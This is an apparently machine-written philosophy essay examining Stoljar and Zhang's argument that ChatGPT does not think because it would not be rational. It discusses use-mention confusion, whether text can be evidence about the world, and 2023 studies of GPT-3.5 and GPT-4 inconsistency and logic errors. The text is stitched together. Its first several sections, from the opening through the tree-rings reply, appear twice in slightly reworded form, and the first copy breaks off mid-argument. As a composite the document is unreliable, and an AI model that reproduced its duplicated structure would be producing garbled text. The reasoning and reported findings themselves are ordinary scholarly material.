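# Is ChatGPT Irrational? The Empirical Premise in Stoljar and Zhang's Argument That ChatGPT Does Not Think

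## What the premise says and what supports it

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) use the argument from rationality to conclude that ChatGPT does not think. The first premise is that thinkers are by nature rational, a view that appears in several forms in the philosophical literature. The second is that ChatGPT, if it thinks at all, is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. This second premise is empirical, so facts about how ChatGPT works and how well it reasons can count for or against it.

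ChatGPT is a chatbot that the company OpenAI released in late 2022. Underneath it is a large language model: a neural network, meaning a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

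After "The cat sat on the", for example, the system gives "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. It picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two stages in building such a chatbot. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text plausibly but converses poorly. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample exchanges and on people's rankings of its replies, which push it towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The weights then stay fixed while people chat with it.

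### The argument and its terms

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, give the fullest published account of the argument's workings that comes from critics, and they thank Stoljar and Zhang for comments on their drafts. They state it for language models in general. For ChatGPT it runs:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

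The argument is valid. By line 1, ChatGPT is rational if it thinks, and by line 2 it is not rational, so it follows that ChatGPT does not think. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject line 1 or line 2.

Line 2, the irrationality premise, is a conditional claim about what ChatGPT's beliefs and inferences would be like if it had any. Accepting it does not commit anyone to the view that ChatGPT has them. In elementary logic, an "if" sentence counts as true whenever its first half is false, so on that reading line 2 is true even of a stone. But defending the premise this way would assume the argument's conclusion, that ChatGPT does not think. A useful defence has to suppose, for the sake of argument, that ChatGPT does think, and then show that it would reason badly.

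What counts as reasoning badly depends on two definitions, which Gottlieb and colleagues take from Stoljar and Zhang:

- A subject is *rational* if and only if, in most cases, it performs correct inferences.
- An inference is *correct* if and only if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

A statement entails a conclusion if its truth guarantees that the conclusion is true, and on the usual understanding it confirms a conclusion if it makes the conclusion more probable. "It rained last night" confirms "the ground is wet" but doesn't entail it, since a tent might have kept the ground dry.

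Neither definition mentions whether the beliefs are true. A person who believes that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, and who concludes that whales have gills, has reasoned correctly to a false conclusion. A lucky guess can be true without any support. So whether an answer from ChatGPT is true or false does not by itself show whether ChatGPT is rational in this sense. The threshold is also lower than the everyday word "rational" suggests, since a reasoner who goes wrong three times in ten is rational by this definition.

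Stoljar and Zhang present the claim about thinkers as something that holds by and large, not as true by definition or metaphysically necessary. They need this qualification because well-known psychological research, begun by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, shows that people judge probabilities by shortcuts that mislead them in predictable ways. Human bias does not refute the qualified claim, since people who make these mistakes still make many sound inferences every day, such as that there is no point in going to a shop that shuts at six when it is already past six. But a generalisation that holds by and large allows exceptions. Birds by and large fly, and it does not follow that a newly discovered bird does. Line 1 is about ChatGPT in particular, which would be a very unusual thinker and so could be an exception.

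The support that Gottlieb and colleagues find for line 1 in Stoljar and Zhang's paper is an illustration. Stoljar and Zhang imagine a thinker that "in no case at all" responds correctly to its evidence, and they judge it better to say that this individual is not a thinker than to say that it is an extremely irrational one.

The definition requires a rational creature to get most inferences right, while the imagined creature gets every one wrong. A creature that gets four inferences in ten right is also not rational by the definition, but someone who agrees that total failure rules out thinking has no reason so far to say the same of this creature. So it matters how badly ChatGPT would fail. The illustration applies directly if the case for the irrationality premise shows that all of ChatGPT's inferences would go wrong, but line 1 still needs further support if the case shows only that more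 than half would.

Gottlieb and colleagues reject line 1 even for the extreme case. To be irrational in the relevant sense is to make incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking. A maths teacher who marks a step as wrong does not decide that the pupil never inferred anything. This is less than a refutation, because a claim that holds only by and large can survive the bare possibility of a hopeless reasoner. But it does leave Stoljar and Zhang owing a reason why "not a thinker" is a better verdict than "a terrible thinker". (The critics' own suggestion is that language models, if they think, only associate ideas, which would make them neither rational nor irrational.)

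### Evidence about words, conclusions about the world

In a footnote, Gottlieb and colleagues attribute this short argument for line 2 to Stoljar and Zhang. If ChatGPT had beliefs, its starting beliefs would always be about statistical patterns among tokens of English, while the beliefs it ended with would be about the world. Moving from one to the other would be a use-mention confusion, the mistake of treating a fact about a word as a fact about the thing it names. An example is concluding that the city of Paris has five letters because the word "Paris" does.

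Here is how it would go for a simple question about geography:

- *Starting belief:* the word "Paris" usually follows the words "the capital of France is".
- *Concluding belief:* Paris is the capital of France.

The starting belief clearly does not entail the conclusion, since people could have written the sentence a million times and been wrong. On this view, it does not confirm the conclusion either, because it is only about which words tend to occur together. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about knowledge. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after a certain string of words is not the same as knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and Shanahan calls conflating the two a category mistake. In another of Shanahan's examples, the words "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" lead to "the Shire" just as reliably as a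 sentence about the first man on the Moon leads to "Neil Armstrong". The pattern looks the same in both sentences, even though one is about a novel and the other is about history.

The claim about confirmation is where the case is weakest. Call the starting belief E and the concluding belief H. In the standard probabilistic treatment, E confirms H exactly when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false:

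P(E | H) > P(E | not-H)

This obviously holds for anyone who knows that people write atlases and encyclopaedias and mostly try to get capitals right. If Lyon were the capital, "Lyon" would usually follow those words, so E gives them excellent evidence for H. The inference depends on a bridging belief, roughly that what people write about capitals tends to be true. That belief is about people and cities, so a thinker whose starting beliefs were all about tokens would not have it.

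If confirmation does not depend on the thinker's other beliefs, and E confirms H simply because texts and capitals are in fact connected in this way, then the step from "Paris" to Paris is a correct inference even as Stoljar and Zhang describe it, and so are many others. If confirmation does depend on those beliefs, the inference is correct only if ChatGPT, taken as a thinker, also has the bridging belief. A defender of the premise should want confirmation to depend on other beliefs, and should expect a dispute about what ChatGPT would believe about the people who wrote its training text. The Frodo example is part of the same dispute, because one sentence in isolation does not mark the Shire as fictional, but the text around the name repeatedly does, by mentioning novels and Tolkien.

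One could defend ChatGPT's rationality by supposing that its conclusions are also about words, for instance that "Paris" is the most likely next token. It is reasonable to infer that prediction from the pattern. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang allow for this possibility but find little consolation in it, since ChatGPT would then make correct inferences only about tokens.

The definition of "rational" doesn't restrict subject matter, so a thinker that made correct inferences about tokens in most cases would be rational, and line 2 would be false of it. The natural repair is to read "rational" as "rational about the world" and "thinks" as "thinks about the world" throughout. The argument is then valid again, but it shows only that ChatGPT does not think about Paris, France and the other things people ask it about. That conclusion is still striking, but it leaves open the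 possibility that ChatGPT might think only about text.

### Mistakes are a separate support

The argument from the kind of evidence does not depend on ChatGPT getting things wrong. If all its starting beliefs were about tokens, a version of ChatGPT that never gave a false answer would still make the same confusion every time. In their abstract, Stoljar and Zhang state the premise as a failure to respond correctly to evidence, and they mention no observed mistakes. Gottlieb and colleagues do not describe them as citing any either.

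Many readers will take "ChatGPT is not rational" as a remark about its mistakes, since the models of 2023 contradicted themselves and made errors on easy puzzles. Arguing from these errors is a legitimate way to support line 2, but it is a different argument from the one based on the kind of evidence. It works only if failures outnumber successes across ChatGPT's inferences in general, not just on questions chosen because they were hard for it. Even then, it would establish failure only in most cases, which would not close the gap in the support for line 1. The argument from the kind of evidence, if it works, shows that every inference ChatGPT makes about the world is incorrect, which is the extreme case the illustration describes.

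The two supports also conflict. An answer to a puzzle about birthdays is a reasoning error only if ChatGPT started from beliefs about birthdays and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. According to the argument from the kind of evidence, ChatGPT would have no such beliefs. A defender can offer the two supports as alternatives but can't combine them.

### Can text be evidence about the world?

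Text can plainly give people evidence about the world. Almost everyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France read it or heard it, and philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. A child with an atlas sees ink on paper, but the child's evidence is that the atlas gives Paris as the capital, not that certain marks stand in a certain order. The child gets from the marks to a belief about the city by understanding the sentence and trusting whoever wrote it.

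So a defender of the premise should claim that ChatGPT is not in a position to use text as evidence about the world the way a reader does, rather than that text is no such evidence. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) illustrates the difference with the example of smoke. People who see smoke infer fire because they know that fire causes smoke, while a language model produces "fire" after "smoke" because the words often occur together as cause and effect.

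In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) answer a similar claim, the sensory grounding objection, which they trace to a 2020 paper by the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. The objection is that a system trained only on the forms of words can't connect them to anything outside language. Stoljar and Zhang end their own paper by contrasting their argument with Bender and Koller's. Goldstein and Levinstein's replies are about whether a model can represent the world, not directly about whether it infers correctly, so each must be adapted before it applies to line 2.

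Their first reply appeals to causation. On some theories, a mental state represents cats because cats cause it. Cats do not act on a language model directly, but they cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes what goes on inside the model. If this longer causal chain is enough, the model's starting beliefs might be about cats rather than the word "cat", and the model would not be confusing the two.

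A defender can accept the chain and deny that it provides evidence. The rings in a tree trunk carry information about past droughts, but the tree has no evidence about droughts. A barometer does not infer anything either, though Goldstein and Levinstein use it to make a different point, that a reading can represent a storm without causing it or being caused by it. I think the defender is right that the chain can help fix what a belief is about without making the next step a good one. But the claim about what the beliefs are about is what weakened the defender's case.

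## What the premise says and what supports it

In *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that ChatGPT does not think. Their argument, called the argument from rationality, has two premises. The first is that thinkers are by nature rational, a view that appears in several forms in the philosophical literature. The second is that ChatGPT, if it thinks at all, is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. Because the second premise is about a particular kind of machine, facts about how the machine works and how well it reasons can count for or against it.

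ChatGPT is a chatbot that the company OpenAI released in late 2022. Underneath it is a large language model: a neural network, meaning a very large set of adjustable numbers (weights) that turn an input into an output. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a run of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

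After "The cat sat on the", for example, the system gives "mat" a high probability and "aardvark" a low one. It picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, divide the training of such a chatbot into two stages. In pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a body of text and code that often runs to trillions of words. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The resulting network continues text plausibly but converses poorly. In posttraining, developers train it further on sample exchanges and on people's rankings of its replies, which push it towards helpful, honest and harmless answers. The weights then stay fixed while people chat with it.

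### The argument and its terms

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, criticise the argument in detail, and they thank Stoljar and Zhang for comments on their drafts. They state it for language models in general. For ChatGPT it runs:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. So ChatGPT does not think.

The argument is valid. By line 1, ChatGPT is rational if it thinks, and by line 2 it is not rational, so it does not think. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject line 1 or line 2.

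Line 2, the irrationality premise, is a conditional. It is a claim about what ChatGPT's beliefs and inferences would be like if it had any, and accepting it doesn't commit anyone to the view that it does. The premise is slightly awkward to argue for because, in elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" clause is false, which would make line 2 true even of a stone. A useful defence can't rely on this rule, because that would assume the conclusion that ChatGPT does not think. The defence has to suppose, for the sake of argument, that ChatGPT thinks, and then show that it reasons badly.

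What counts as reasoning badly depends on two definitions, which Gottlieb and colleagues take from Stoljar and Zhang:

- A subject is *rational* if and only if, in most cases, it performs correct inferences.
- An inference is *correct* if and only if the beliefs it starts from entail or confirm the belief it ends with.

A statement entails a conclusion if it guarantees that the conclusion is true, and confirms it, on the usual understanding, if it makes the conclusion more probable. "It rained last night" confirms "the ground is wet" but doesn't entail it, since a tent might have kept the ground dry.

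Neither definition mentions whether the beliefs are true. Someone who believes that whales are fish and that all fish have gills, and who concludes that whales have gills, has correctly inferred a false conclusion. A lucky guess can be true even though nothing supported it. So the truth or falsity of an answer from ChatGPT does not by itself show whether ChatGPT is rational in this sense. The threshold for rationality is also lower than the everyday word suggests, since a reasoner who goes wrong three times in ten is rational by this definition.

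Stoljar and Zhang present the claim about thinkers as something that holds by and large, not as true by definition or metaphysically necessary. Human bias therefore does not refute it. A well-known body of psychology, begun by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in the 1970s, shows that people judge probabilities by shortcuts that mislead them in predictable ways. But somebody who fails one of those puzzles still makes many sound inferences in a day (the shop shuts at six, it is past six, so there is no point in going). A generalisation that holds by and large also allows exceptions. Birds by and large fly, but it does not follow that a newly discovered bird does. Line 1 is about ChatGPT in particular, which would be a very unusual thinker and so might be an exception.

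The support that Gottlieb and colleagues find for line 1 in the paper is an illustration. Stoljar and Zhang imagine a thinker that "in no case at all" responds correctly to its evidence, and they judge it better to say that this individual is not a thinker than that it is an extremely irrational one.

The creature in this illustration gets every inference wrong, but a creature that got four in ten right would also fail to be rational under the definition. Someone who agrees that total failure rules out thinking has no reason so far to say the same of partial failure. If the case for the irrationality premise shows that all of ChatGPT's inferences would go wrong, the illustration applies directly. If it shows only that more than half would, line 1 still needs further support.

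Gottlieb and colleagues reject line 1 even for the extreme case. To be irrational in the relevant sense is to make incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and inferring is a kind of thinking. A maths teacher who marks a step as wrong does not decide that the pupil never inferred anything. This is less than a refutation, because a claim that holds only by and large can survive the bare possibility of a hopeless reasoner. But it does leave Stoljar and Zhang owing a reason why "not a thinker" is a better verdict than "a terrible thinker". (The critics' own suggestion is that language models, if they think, only associate ideas, which would make them neither rational nor irrational.)

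### Evidence about words, conclusions about the world

In a footnote, Gottlieb and colleagues attribute a short argument for line 2 to Stoljar and Zhang. On this argument, if ChatGPT had beliefs, it would always start from beliefs about statistical patterns among tokens of English and end with beliefs about the world. Moving from one to the other would be a use-mention confusion, the mistake of treating a fact about a word as a fact about the thing the word names. An example is concluding that the city of Paris has five letters because the word "Paris" does.

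Here is how it would go for a simple question about geography:

- *Starting belief:* the word "Paris" usually follows the words "the capital of France is".
- *Concluding belief:* Paris is the capital of France.

The starting belief clearly does not entail the conclusion, since people could have written the sentence a million times and been wrong. On this view, it does not confirm the conclusion either, because it is only about which words occur together. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, makes a similar point about knowledge with the example of Burundi, which lies south of Rwanda. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow a certain string of words is different from knowing where Burundi is, and Shanahan calls confusing the two a category mistake. In another of Shanahan's examples, the model completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with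 "the Shire" in the same way that it completes a sentence about the first person on the Moon with "Neil Armstrong", although the first sentence is about a novel and the second is about history.

The claim about confirmation is where the case is weakest. Call the starting belief E and the concluding belief H. In the standard probabilistic treatment, E confirms H exactly when E is more likely if H is true than if H is false:

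P(E | H) > P(E | not-H)

This obviously holds for anyone who knows that people write atlases and encyclopaedias and mostly try to get capitals right. If Lyon were the capital, "Lyon" would usually follow those words. For such a person, E is excellent evidence for H because they hold a bridging belief, roughly that what people write about capitals tends to be true. This belief is about people and cities, so a thinker whose starting beliefs were all about tokens would not have it.

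It matters, then, whether confirmation depends on the thinker's other beliefs. If it does not, and E confirms H simply because texts and capitals are in fact connected in this way, then the step from "Paris" to Paris is a correct inference even as Stoljar and Zhang describe it, and so are many others. If it does, the inference is correct only if ChatGPT, taken as a thinker, also has the bridging belief. A defender of the premise should want this stricter reading, and should expect an argument over what ChatGPT would believe about the people who wrote its training text. The Frodo example is part of the same argument. A single sentence does not mark the Shire as fictional, but the text around the name repeatedly does, by mentioning novels and Tolkien.

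One could try to defend ChatGPT's rationality by suggesting that its conclusions are also about words, for instance that "Paris" is the most likely next token. Inferring that prediction from the pattern would be reasonable. Gottlieb and colleagues report that Stoljar and Zhang allow for this possibility but consider it little consolation, since ChatGPT would then make correct inferences only about tokens.

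The definition of "rational" doesn't restrict what a thinker reasons about. A thinker that made correct inferences about tokens in most cases would therefore be rational, and line 2 would be false of it. The natural repair is to read "rational" as "rational about the world" and "thinks" as "thinks about the world" throughout. The argument is then valid again, but it shows only that ChatGPT does not think about Paris, France and the other things people ask it about. That conclusion is still striking, but it leaves open the possibility that ChatGPT thinks only about text.

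### Mistakes are a separate support

The argument from the kind of evidence does not depend on ChatGPT giving false answers. A version of ChatGPT that never gave a false answer would still commit the same confusion every time if its starting beliefs were all about tokens. In their abstract, Stoljar and Zhang state the premise in terms of a failure to respond correctly to evidence and mention no observed mistakes. Gottlieb and colleagues, in their account, do not report Stoljar and Zhang citing any either.

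Line 2 could also be supported by pointing to ChatGPT's mistakes. Many readers will take "ChatGPT is not rational" that way, because the models of 2023 contradicted themselves and failed easy puzzles. This argument from errors is legitimate, but it requires that most of ChatGPT's inferences be incorrect across its reasoning in general, not only on questions picked because they were hard for it. Even then, it would establish failure only in most cases, so the gap in the support for line 1 would remain. If the argument from the kind of evidence works, all of ChatGPT's inferences about the world are incorrect, which is the extreme case that the illustration describes.

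The two supports also conflict. Calling an answer to a puzzle about birthdays a reasoning error assumes that ChatGPT started from beliefs about birthdays and drew a conclusion that did not follow from them. But according to the argument from the kind of evidence, ChatGPT would have no such beliefs. A defender can therefore offer the two supports as alternatives, but can't combine them to make a stronger case.

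### Can text be evidence about the world?

People can plainly get evidence about the world from words. Hardly anyone who believes that Paris is the capital of France has checked with the French government. They read it or heard it, and philosophers call this kind of evidence testimony. When a child reads this in an atlas, the child's evidence is that the atlas lists Paris as the capital, not that ink marks appear in a certain order. To learn about the city from those marks, the child has to understand the sentence and trust whoever wrote it.

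So a defender of the premise should claim that ChatGPT is in no position to use text as evidence about the world the way a reader does, rather than that text is no such evidence. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) illustrates the difference with smoke. People who see smoke infer fire because they know that fire causes smoke, while a language model produces "fire" after "smoke" because the words so often occur together as cause and effect.

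In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) respond to a closely related claim, the sensory grounding objection. They address the version Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published in 2020, which says that a system trained only on the forms of words can't connect them to anything outside. Stoljar and Zhang end their paper by contrasting their argument with Bender and Koller's. Goldstein and Levinstein's replies concern whether a model can represent the world, not directly whether it infers correctly, so each needs some adapting before it bears on line 2.

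One reply appeals to the view, held in some theories, that a mental state represents cats because cats cause it. Cats affect a language model indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats, and that writing shapes what goes on inside the model. If this longer causal chain is enough, the model's starting beliefs might be about cats rather than the word "cat", and the model would not be confusing the two.

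A defender can accept the chain and deny that it provides evidence. A tree's rings carry information about past droughts, but the tree has no evidence about droughts. That seems right, and the chain may help determine what a belief is about without making the next step a good one. But Stoljar and Zhang's charge, as their critics report it, was that the starting beliefs are about the wrong thing, and the chain counts against that.

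Goldstein and Levinstein also describe what looks very like the missing bridging belief. They say a capable enough system that received only text could form hypotheses about what produced it, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. From encyclopaedia articles, it could guess what kind of writers and what kind of world would produce them. They admit that direct evidence of language models doing this is limited, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Shai and colleagues. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on symbols from an artificial process with hidden states, each of which makes some symbols more likely than others. An ideal observer would use the symbols to keep updating its probabilities for the hidden states. The researchers found those probabilities represented in the networks' internal activity, in the geometrical pattern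 that theory predicts.

Evidence also comes from less abstract cases. Li and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or any picture of a board. A separate program could read from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed that activity to represent a different board position, the model's predicted moves changed to match. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that Meta's language model Llama-2, also trained only on text, encodes where places are and when events happened.

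A defender can say quite a lot about the Othello result. The list of moves determines the position on the board, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a fact about the list, and Goldstein and Levinstein themselves remark that the rules of Othello work rather like a grammar. The map is harder to explain away. Even if it only summarizes which place names occur near which, a summary of word patterns that matches actual geography is more or less what one would expect a belief about geography learned from books to look like. These experiments make it hard to insist that the starting beliefs would *always* be about tokens, but they do not show that any model has the further belief that writers are generally reliable about capitals.

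The last reply is that the objection is fragile. Models such as GPT-4o and Gemini take in images as well as text, and process both in a shared internal space, where a photograph of a cat and the word "cat" end up near each other. OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT in May 2024, some months before Stoljar and Zhang's paper came out, so a premise that ChatGPT's evidence consists only of words was already out of date as a description of the product.

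A defender of the premise could answer that an image reaches the network as numbers, just as a word does, so the evidence is now about patterns among words and pixels. But sight reaches the brain as nerve signals, and nobody concludes that people's beliefs are all about their optic nerves. If a person's evidence can be about the cat rather than the signal, the defender needs to explain why ChatGPT's evidence can't be. Lack of senses is not an adequate reason. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, takes no position on whether language models think, but argues that there could in principle be sophisticated thinkers with no senses, though such a thinker might still have too little evidence about France.

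The most obvious reason for the premise is the training objective. ChatGPT learned by predicting tokens, so its beliefs would be about tokens. Millière and Buckner call a closely related move the redescription fallacy. It confuses the task that shaped a system with a full account of what the system does, and it leaves out posttraining, which optimises for other things. Goldstein and Levinstein add that representing the world may be an efficient way to predict text, since some grasp of physics would help predict the next word of a physics textbook. The premise is also about what ChatGPT would believe *if* it were a thinker, and people normally work out what a thinker believes from what would make sense of its behaviour. If a user asks for a weekend in the French capital and gets a plausible plan for Paris, the belief that makes sense of the plan is about Paris.

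The defender has a better argument, based on the ability to check claims. Someone who is unsure what lies south of Rwanda can look at a map, ask a friend or go there. Shanahan argues that a bare language model cannot check its words against external reality or any other outside standard of truth, such as the agreement of other speakers. On this view, the child with the atlas differs from ChatGPT in being able to find out that the atlas is wrong, which entitles the child to treat it as evidence about France and not just as a pattern of ink. A defender should prefer this argument because it does not rely on a doubtful step from training to content. But Shanahan applies it to the bare model and to simple question-answering systems built on one, and allows that a larger system might meet the standard. Language models now work inside systems that browse the web, run programs and revise a plan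 when a test fails. To extend the argument to those systems, a defender would have to claim that the results of a search or a test are only more tokens, which raises the problem about optic nerves again.

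## Inconsistency and elementary errors in the models of 2023

The argument from errors depends on a record of what ChatGPT got wrong, and researchers soon compiled a long one. In 2023 ChatGPT ran on either GPT-3.5, which powered it at launch, or the stronger GPT-4, which OpenAI released that March. Both are now old models, so these are past failures. Some of their answers changed when only the wording of a question changed, and others broke simple rules about negation, order or transitivity. The models also took invalid steps in elementary logic and made mistakes in arithmetic and probability.

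### Answers that conflict with each other

Jang and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Consistency Analysis of ChatGPT*, looked for conflicts between a model's answers. They asked a question about a pair of sentences, changed the pair in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, and asked again. Each question was whether one sentence follows from the other, whether the two mean the same, or whether a word has the same sense in both. The researchers used versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 from May and July 2023, and sampled 200 items from each of the larger test sets.

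The clearest failures came from paraphrase. One item began with the statement that kids were playing in water in the middle of a street. ChatGPT answered that this contradicts "Kids are running from zombies" but entails "Children are fleeing from zombies". The model also changed its answers when it had written the paraphrase itself.

ChatGPT also made errors with negation. It treated a report that a US president arrives later in the week as equivalent to a sentence saying that Mr Bush arrives on Tuesday, and also to one saying that he doesn't. A sentence and its negation can't both mean the same as a third sentence. *Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (2023) reports that the step-by-step reasoning of dozens of models was not robust to swaps such as "implausible" for "plausible".

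Symmetry is the rule that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. In one pair of sentences, the first described a man climbing while a boy holds the rope, and the second described a man holding the rope for a boy. ChatGPT labeled the pair a contradiction in one order and an entailment in the other.

*Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) gives a clear example of a transitivity failure in Macaw, a question-answering model older than ChatGPT. Macaw answered that a sparrow is a bird and that a bird has feet, but that a sparrow does not have feet. ChatGPT made a similar mistake with the word "carry". It answered that airwaves carry sound in the same sense in which sound carries over water, and in the same sense in which people carry camping gear, but that the last two senses differ from each other.

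The table gives the rates of conflict that Jang and Lukasiewicz found with one of their two prompt wordings, from the test set with the lowest rate to the one with the highest.

| What the rule requires | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer after a paraphrase | 9.4–20.0% | 12.5–19.0% |
| Same answer after the model's own paraphrase | 13.7–20.5% | 12.5–22.0% |
| Different answer after a negation | 11.1–26.0% | 7.8–33.5% |
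| Same answer in either order | 5.0–45.0% | 2.0–54.5% |
| Transitive answers | 2.1–12.3% | 2.3–3.6% |

Some of the higher figures overstate the problem. Suppose a model wrongly answers that two sentences differ in meaning, and then answers that the first also differs from the negation of the second. These two answers don't conflict. Jang and Lukasiewicz therefore did a second count of only the cases where the model had answered correctly. On that count, both models broke the negation rule less than 8% of the time on every test set.

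GPT-4's 54.5%, the only figure in the table above half, should also be read with caution. The researchers asked whether one passage follows from another, and expected a "no" to remain a "no" when the passages were swapped. That rule works for contradiction but not for entailment in general. "A dog is barking" does not entail "A poodle is barking", but the reverse entailment holds, so some of the changed answers may have been right. The rate fell to 20.7% on the stricter count. It also fell from 54.5% to 17.0% under the other prompt wording, though such a large change between two prompts with the same meaning is itself a kind of inconsistency.

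### Invalid steps in simple logic

In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) used 21 problems rather than a large test set, writing or adapting each by hand so that GPT-4 could not have memorised the answers. Arkoudas examined GPT-4's explanations line by line and found that it solved none of the problems.

One problem tested modus tollens, the rule that if P implies Q, and Q is false of some thing, then P is false of it too:

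P(x) → Q(x), not-Q(a), therefore not-P(a)

Arkoudas asked for a case in which P(x) implies Q(x), Q(a) is false and P(a) is true. There is no such case. GPT-4 gave a supposed example anyway, with "even" for P, "positive" for Q and −2 for a. The number −2 is even and not positive, but being even does not imply being positive. GPT-4's answer included this point but still ended with the claim that all the conditions held. When questioned further, it produced an admission that there might be no such case, and then a "proof" that there was one.

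Another problem needed only common sense. Mable's heart rate was measured at 9 a.m. and her blood pressure at 7 p.m., and she died at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 answered that it was impossible to say for certain, although it also said that she was alive at both measurements.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested single steps of logic on a larger scale, with 25 models. In a typical question, the premises were that Chris finished a race if Alex did and that Chris did not finish, and the model had to judge whether it followed that Alex did not finish. For each form of argument, the researchers used 20 ordinary examples and 20 with nonsense words (one "flugel" was "zargled"), which kept models from relying on general knowledge. They mixed valid forms with common fallacies, such as concluding that Mary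 was at the wedding because Sue was there and Sue would be there if Mary was. In the basic version, models could answer only "yes" or "no". The right answer was "yes" for half of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 50%.

The two versions of GPT-4 from the first half of 2023 scored 91.7% and 95.6%. Versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 53% and 56%, which is hardly better than always saying "yes".

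GPT-4 had trouble with "might" and "must". "Mary might not have been at the wedding" and "It's not the case that Mary must have been at the wedding" follow from each other. Anyone who accepts this should give the same answer about the validity of two arguments that differ only in which of these phrases they use. Holliday and colleagues found that even the GPT-4 models gave logically inconsistent answers across such arguments.

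### Slips in arithmetic and probability

Arkoudas asked GPT-4 to pick two numbers between 1381 and 1453 and multiply them. It picked 1405 and 1421 and gave the product as 1,996,025. The correct product is 1,996,505.

Some wrong answers of this kind contain correct inferences. Arkoudas also showed GPT-4 a formula with 27 negation signs in front of it and asked how many there were. GPT-4 counted 28 and reasoned that, since 28 is even, the negations cancel out. The count was wrong, but the inference from it was correct. On Stoljar and Zhang's definition, that inference counts in GPT-4's favour.

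In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* (*Royal Society Open Science*, 2024), Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested seven models on 12 psychology tasks involving probability and other kinds of judgement, most of them designed by Tversky, Kahneman and others to expose human errors. They gave each model every task ten times because the answers varied. The original version of one task requires working out a conditional probability from facts about AIDS testing. GPT-4 answered this same question correctly in five runs and incorrectly in five.

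Across all tasks, GPT-4 reached the right answer by sound reasoning in 69.2% of runs, compared with 55.0% for Anthropic's Claude 2 and 29.2% for GPT-3.5. Every model did worse on tasks that needed calculation. Most of the wrong answers differed from the ones people tend to give. GPT-3.5 showed the expected human bias in 21.7% of runs and made other errors in about 44%. In one run, Google's chatbot Bard correctly worked out that a puzzle required turning over two cards but named only one in its answer.

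### Do the failures add up to most inferences?

GPT-3.5's score of 29.2% on the psychology tasks most clearly falls short of Stoljar and Zhang's standard of correct inference in most cases. Its scores on simple logic are not much more encouraging, since a model can get 55% on that test while barely telling valid arguments from invalid ones. The argument from errors therefore has some real evidence behind it for the original ChatGPT, but much less for GPT-4.

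But psychologists chose these tasks because people get them wrong, and a test built from hard items does not sample all of a model's inferences. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Let *w* be the share of ChatGPT's inferences that are as hard for it as the psychology tasks, where GPT-3.5 fell short about 71% of the time. Suppose, purely for illustration, that it went wrong in 10% of the rest. Failures would then be a majority only if

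0.71*w* + 0.10(1 − *w*) > 0.5

which requires *w* to be greater than about 0.66. Roughly two thirds of everything ChatGPT inferred would have to be as hard for it as a psychologist's puzzle. Most of what people asked it was nothing like that, and even a reply about train times involves many small inferences, such as that a later train arrives too late for the meeting. Nobody has counted these, and it's not obvious how one would. The sentence pairs that Jang and Lukasiewicz used are closer to ordinary language, and there the conflicts were nearly always well under half.

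In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) directly compare ten OpenAI models with 455 people. They gave the models 150 short problems with tempting wrong answers, and gave the people samples of the same problems. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, quotes a typical one. If the lilies in a lake double every day and cover the whole lake in 10 days, how long do they take to cover half of it? The answer is nine days, but many people say five.

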